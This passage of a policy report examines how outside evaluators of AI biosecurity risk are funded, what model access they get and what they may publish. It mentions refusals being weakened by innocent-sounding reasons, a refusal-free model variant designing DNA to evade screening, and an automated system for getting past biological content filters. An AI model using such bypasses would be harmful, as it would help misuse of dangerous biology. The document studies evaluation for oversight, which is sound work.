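An evaluator can also lack independence because it helped make the model safe. SecureBio helped in this way by supplying developers with training data and lists of dangerous topics. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* presents measuring the danger and developing remedies with AI companies as two halves of the same programme. If SecureBio finds that a model contains too much knowledge about dangerous viruses, it may have found a fault in its own advice.

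SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts. It designed the prompts to help developers decide what to remove from training data and what their models should refuse, and it also uses them to score the resulting models. A developer that adopts SecureBio's view of what is dangerous will therefore tend to score well, while one that disagrees for good reasons may look careless. If SecureBio has overlooked a dangerous topic, both the safeguard and the test could miss it.

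SecureBio does not pass every model. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did poorly on BioTIER. Few people know enough virology to decide what a model should not learn, and barring them from testing models would waste their knowledge. A practical compromise would be to state in each assessment whether the developer had used SecureBio's data or advice. SecureBio's rules already require it to disclose conflicts of interest other than funding, which could reasonably include such use. Its GPT-5.5 report and GPT-5.6 Sol summary do not include this information.

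### Pressure towards alarm

Some of SecureBio's funders give money because they are worried about AI or pandemics, which gives SecureBio an incentive to make the danger look large. Open Philanthropy classed its grant for the virology study under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The AI team's most worrying results also help SecureBio's Detection division raise money. When it announced the OpenAI Foundation grant, SecureBio argued that early warning had become urgent partly because models now outscore every human expert it has tested.

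Kaufman himself asks readers to look out for reports that are unfairly negative because SecureBio is trying too hard to prove its independence. His critic pushed him in that direction, urging SecureBio to state at the top of every report that AI development should slow down or stop. Kaufman agreed with the sentiment, and gives more than half his income to such causes, but refused because he thought the statement would distract readers from the technical work and lead many to dismiss that work.

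SecureBio's recent results don't suggest that it consistently exaggerates. In its GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio noted that the model set no record on tasks such as designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot. When a version of GPT-5.6 Sol did set a record for evading DNA screening, SecureBio added that the method would be inconvenient for an attacker. These qualifications make a report less alarming and probably less useful for fundraising. Its choice of what to test is harder to assess, because an organisation founded to prevent catastrophic pandemics will naturally look hardest for abilities that could cause one.

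### Deloitte and Signature Science

The commercial firms face the same pressures, except that they have less to gain from public alarm. Contractors need repeat business to survive. If Deloitte had been dissatisfied with how Anthropic reported the uplift trial that Deloitte graded, it would have had to object to a client in public. Both firms also helped write the long-form virology tasks that Anthropic uses. If Anthropic asked either firm whether those tasks were adequate, the firm would be judging its own work.

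The Enron case is especially relevant to a firm as large as Deloitte. One department of a consultancy can grade a developer's trial while other departments advise that developer or use its products, even if the scientists doing the grading have no part in those deals. Accounting rules limit what Deloitte may sell to its audit clients, but these rules protect the financial audit and do not show whether a biosecurity grader has other business with an AI company.

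Signature Science has a narrower interest. It sells the design of laboratory studies on AI, so it would benefit if developers came to see such studies as necessary. That is no reason to distrust its experiments, which may well be better evidence than benchmarks. A developer could help readers by stating in its system card what it paid each firm to do, whether the firm was free to publish its own account, and what other business the firm had with the developer.

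### A common assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they proposed this in July 2025, the leading companies were spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have owed roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare these amounts with the fees that large US companies pay their financial auditors.

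Koivula and Tlaie take their model from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. The precedent suggests that an industry can pay for inspections without each company hiring its own inspector. Part of this arrangement already exists, because the Frontier Model Forum gives SecureBio research grants. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Forum provide the fund's first money and that an independent nonprofit run it, with advice from industry and civil society.

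Such a fund would greatly weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract. It would also give evaluators a steadier income and make them less reliant on donors who are worried about AI. But the companies would still supply the money, and they might all want cheap, quick or lenient assessments. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked the fund's choices could stop paying.

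The fund alone would not give evaluators access to an unwilling company. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also call for guaranteed access, a protected way for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. The fund also would not prevent a developer's affiliated foundation from making a grant to another division of the evaluator, as the OpenAI Foundation did, unless the fund's eligibility rules covered such grants. The fund would need a separate rule to stop evaluators from testing safeguards they had helped to design.

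Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate after a set period so that they don't grow too close to one company. That would be difficult in biosecurity. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, the newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described SecureBio's tests as the only independent results available, apart from an inconclusive study of the model's ability to act autonomously. A fund could pay to train more biosecurity evaluators, but until there are several good ones, rotation could replace an experienced team with a weaker one.

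## What evaluators are allowed to see and publish

Even an evaluator with no financial tie to a developer can judge only what the developer lets it see. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week before OpenAI released it, and the model's refusals made it hard for two of SecureBio's three scientists to find the limits of the model's knowledge in their specialties. METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI models can act on their own, spent seven weeks reviewing one section of an Anthropic risk report. It saw unpublished evidence and found an error that no reader of the public version could have caught.

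### What different kinds of access can show

An ordinary account is a poor way to measure a model's ability. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, because some of their prompts were refused or sent to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Such a test measures roughly what an ordinary user gets, not what an attacker could get by getting around the safeguards.

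OpenAI gave SecureBio more access than this for GPT-5.5. The content filter was off, but the model still had its trained refusals. These hardly affected the knowledge tests, because the model declined fewer than 5% of the questions on each one. On most of the protein design tasks, however, the model refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to conclude anything from the remaining attempts.

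SecureBio could not tell how well the finished product would refuse high-risk prompts. The checkpoint refused fewer of them than GPT-5.4 had, but GPT-5.4 had its content filter on at the time, so the comparison meant little. The scientists spent 22 hours with the model, about seven hours each. In that time they noticed that an innocent-sounding reason could sometimes weaken a refusal, but they could not learn what a determined attacker could get after weeks of trying.

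For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to a refusal-free variant as well as the version meant for release. The release version refused outright to design DNA that would evade screening, while the refusal-free variant usually succeeded. With only the release version, SecureBio could not have told whether the model was unable to do the task or merely trained to decline it. The difference matters because someone may later find a way around the refusals.

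An evaluator needs the model with all its safeguards on to assess how hard it would be for a member of the public to get the same answer that a refusal-free variant gives. SecureBio tested the safeguards only after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group, so the model's poor result came too late to affect that first release.

SecureBio also had to rely on OpenAI to say which of several checkpoints best represented the model it planned to launch. If the developer changes the model afterwards, the evaluator's scores may no longer apply. Such a change could be why GPT-5.5's two scores on World-Class Bio differ by about six points. Fathom, which wants accredited bodies to verify AI systems, argues in its essay *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that evaluation has to be repeated as models change, because a system that passed last month may behave differently today.

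### Who controls the published account

SecureBio published its rules for assessments in mid-2026. The rules expand on AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that SecureBio wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026), a biosecurity newsletter, lists METR, the research group Epoch AI and a dozen universities among the institutions behind the standard.

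Under AEF-1 as SecureBio applies it, the evaluator chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. The developer sees each report before publication and may point out confidential business information, which SecureBio can then remove. SecureBio may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. It also commits to naming the model versions it tested, saying if its access was too limited to judge something important, and saying whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

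SecureBio's rules are strong as written, but they leave some hard cases unresolved. The way a content filter works may be a trade secret and also the reason the filter failed. The rules do not specify who decides whether to publish such a detail, and an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to give in to the developer. SecureBio can also request, but not require, a model variant that does not refuse prompts. If the developer declines, SecureBio must tell readers under its rules about any gap this leaves in the evaluation.

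SecureBio itself withholds hazardous material, which it identifies from BioTIER, its list of prompts that models should refuse, or by consulting academics, governments and civil society. Its GPT-5.5 report quotes a reply in which the model declined to recommend a protein design tool for a dangerous purpose and then named several suitable ones. The report replaces the purpose and the tools with descriptions in brackets, so readers can see that the model did not really refuse but can't learn which tools it named.

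SecureBio has to stop developers from training models on its tests, which would make the scores meaningless. It keeps a holdout set of questions that it shows to nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the rest. If a model did much better on the shared questions, that would raise the suspicion that it had been trained on them. SecureBio also puts canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text, into its tests so that it can trace leaks. When it runs a private test for a developer, it keeps the answers to itself and reports only summary scores, so that the developer can't target individual tasks.

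Outsiders cannot check whether hidden questions are any good. This matters because the Virology Capabilities Test contained a few questions on which the models may have been right and the answer key wrong. One solution is to show the questions to a second evaluator. OpenAI did something similar with GeneBench-Pro, its own test of computational biology. According to *Five Things*, OpenAI published ten of the 129 problems, gave another 50 to the testing firm Artificial Analysis for independent scoring, and kept the rest private.

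Developers can have equally good reasons to withhold some information. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against chemical and biological misuse, Anthropic says the internal version contains proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses. The first two are sound reasons for redaction, but the third is weaker because Anthropic could have published the analyses and labelled them as preliminary.

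A more recent case shows how strong the security argument can be. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built an automated system to look for ways past its biological content filters. The system took one to two days, and in all 24 comparisons it matched or beat the best entry from outside researchers who had spent weeks or months on the same problems for a reward. Anthropic plans to publish more about this work, but a full description could help attackers as much as defenders. Anthropic could still let a biosecurity evaluator examine the system in private and publish an opinion on it.

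Canada's AI safety institute has proposed a similar balance, according to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute. Under the proposal, evaluators should state clearly what a test was for and how they ran it, but withhold weapons-related details, sensitive datasets and methods of breaking safeguards.

Contract work generally gives outsiders less control over the published account. Deloitte graded Anthropic's uplift trial, but Anthropic reported the results. Readers cannot tell from such an account whether the graders would have drawn the same conclusion.

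In 2025, Ho and Berg found that benchmarks were the only biological risk tests in developers' model cards whose results outsiders could clearly interpret. Benchmarks made up about 40% of these tests for Anthropic, 50% for OpenAI and 80% for Google DeepMind. For the other tests, the developers gave too little information for outsiders to tell what a score meant. Anthropic relied most on these other tests, which may come closer to measuring real danger, but its results were harder for outsiders to check.

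### Reviewing the developer's own case

Testing a model reveals little about how its developer handles it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological content filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nobody at Anthropic received a warning. An evaluator testing the public service would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

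Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. It had searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it concluded that similar problems were now more likely. Its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk as of February from very low to low.

A reviewer who could question Anthropic's staff and read internal documents might have asked about the contractors. SecureBio's review of an Anthropic risk report describes this kind of access, in which the assessor sees all the unpublished data behind the risk judgement, gets answers to follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusion. Even with this access, an assessor might miss a gap that the company had overlooked.

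METR describes such an exercise in detail in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR received an internal review of the report, the questions from a staff survey and some results of internal monitoring. It also drew on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had shown it five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

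Anthropic based its argument mainly on the survey, which asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The most reassuring answer available was that this was less than 50% likely within three months, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Five employees initially gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

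In correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly given the reassuring answer. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. It thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to support that conclusion.

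This is a good example of what deep access can achieve, but it contains little about biological weapons. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, saying it lacked the expertise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in the version METR reviewed, gave new kinds of chemical and biological weapon the highest risk rating of any of its four categories, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". METR also noticed that Anthropic was using AI research as an early indicator for other sciences, assuming that models would automate it first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. A biosecurity evaluator would be better placed to judge whether models might automate biology first.

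METR's greater access came with weaker rights to publish. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive information from the review or veto its publication, though it did neither. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been conspicuous. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. It published two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's original report and one that accounted for the expected corrections, so that readers could see which criticisms had led to changes.

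The critics of the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card broadly accepted its conclusion, but without this access they could not settle some of their doubts about how Anthropic had tested the model. They estimated that in one test of designing RNA sequences, the human participants had received two to ten times the resources given to the model. More computing time might or might not have raised the model's score. Anthropic could find out by rerunning the test, and an assessor with the unpublished results might already know.

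Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of that conclusion, so the critics asked for one that would give the assessor at least the kind of access SecureBio's report describes.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report when Anthropic published it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by Mowshowitz, recommends that the trust do so next time. Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by how many embarrassing facts Anthropic had volunteered, provided that it had not left out the worst ones. An outside reviewer could help check whether it had.

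In October Anthropic said it had recently committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would get deeper access to its models and internal information than outsiders usually have. It also promised to publish, by December 15, 2026, a proposal on how governments could support such access, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence. Embedded evaluators might notice problems, like the missing filters, that someone reviewing only finished documents would not see. But working alongside the people they assess could make it harder for them to stay independent.

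### Proposals for better access

Developers prefer to decide case by case whether to arrange an outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes "fit-for-purpose" assessments that developers arrange "where appropriate". This lets a company limit hazardous information to a few people it trusts, and avoids using scarce biosecurity experts on models that pose little danger. But the company also decides what is appropriate, and companies with the weakest safety cases have the most reason to avoid a review.

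A second approach is to make developers report their tests more fully. SecureBio staff helped write STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Better reporting would address much of what Ho and Berg found and cost far less than a full audit. But it would not have exposed the mistake in Anthropic's staff survey, because the published summary looked complete. METR learned of the missing answer only because it could ask.

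Advocates of auditing argue that transparency is not enough when the important details are confidential and take an expert to interpret. They have proposed four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, where auditors examine a system for a limited time, to AAL-4, where they continuously verify the company's claims using methods that should work even if someone is trying to deceive them. These labels would help readers of system cards, which now use "external testing" to describe very different amounts of scrutiny. AAL-4 would be hard to provide in biosecurity because there are few qualified evaluators.

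Some of the conflict over secrecy may have a technical solution. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods for protecting the evaluator's tests and the developer's model from each other. In principle, SecureBio could then run its holdout questions without revealing them to OpenAI, and OpenAI could share a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests with less worry about theft. These methods would not help with reviewing a risk report, which depends on people reading documents and asking difficult questions.

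All the access described so far depended on the developer's agreement, but legislators have begun to take an interest. *Five Things* reports that Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills related to independent verification organisations, the accredited bodies that Fathom promotes. In the European Union, a draft code of practice for general-purpose AI included external evaluation among its measures. Anthropic also supports some legal obligations. It calls independent evaluation a core element of its policy proposals, where it lists biological weapons first among the catastrophic risks that the law should cover.

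If a law required only that an outside evaluator assess the model, a developer could comply by giving the evaluator one week with a checkpoint that refuses the most important questions. To require more, legislators would have to specify which versions of the model and which internal records an evaluator may see, and whether the developer can stop the evaluator from publishing.
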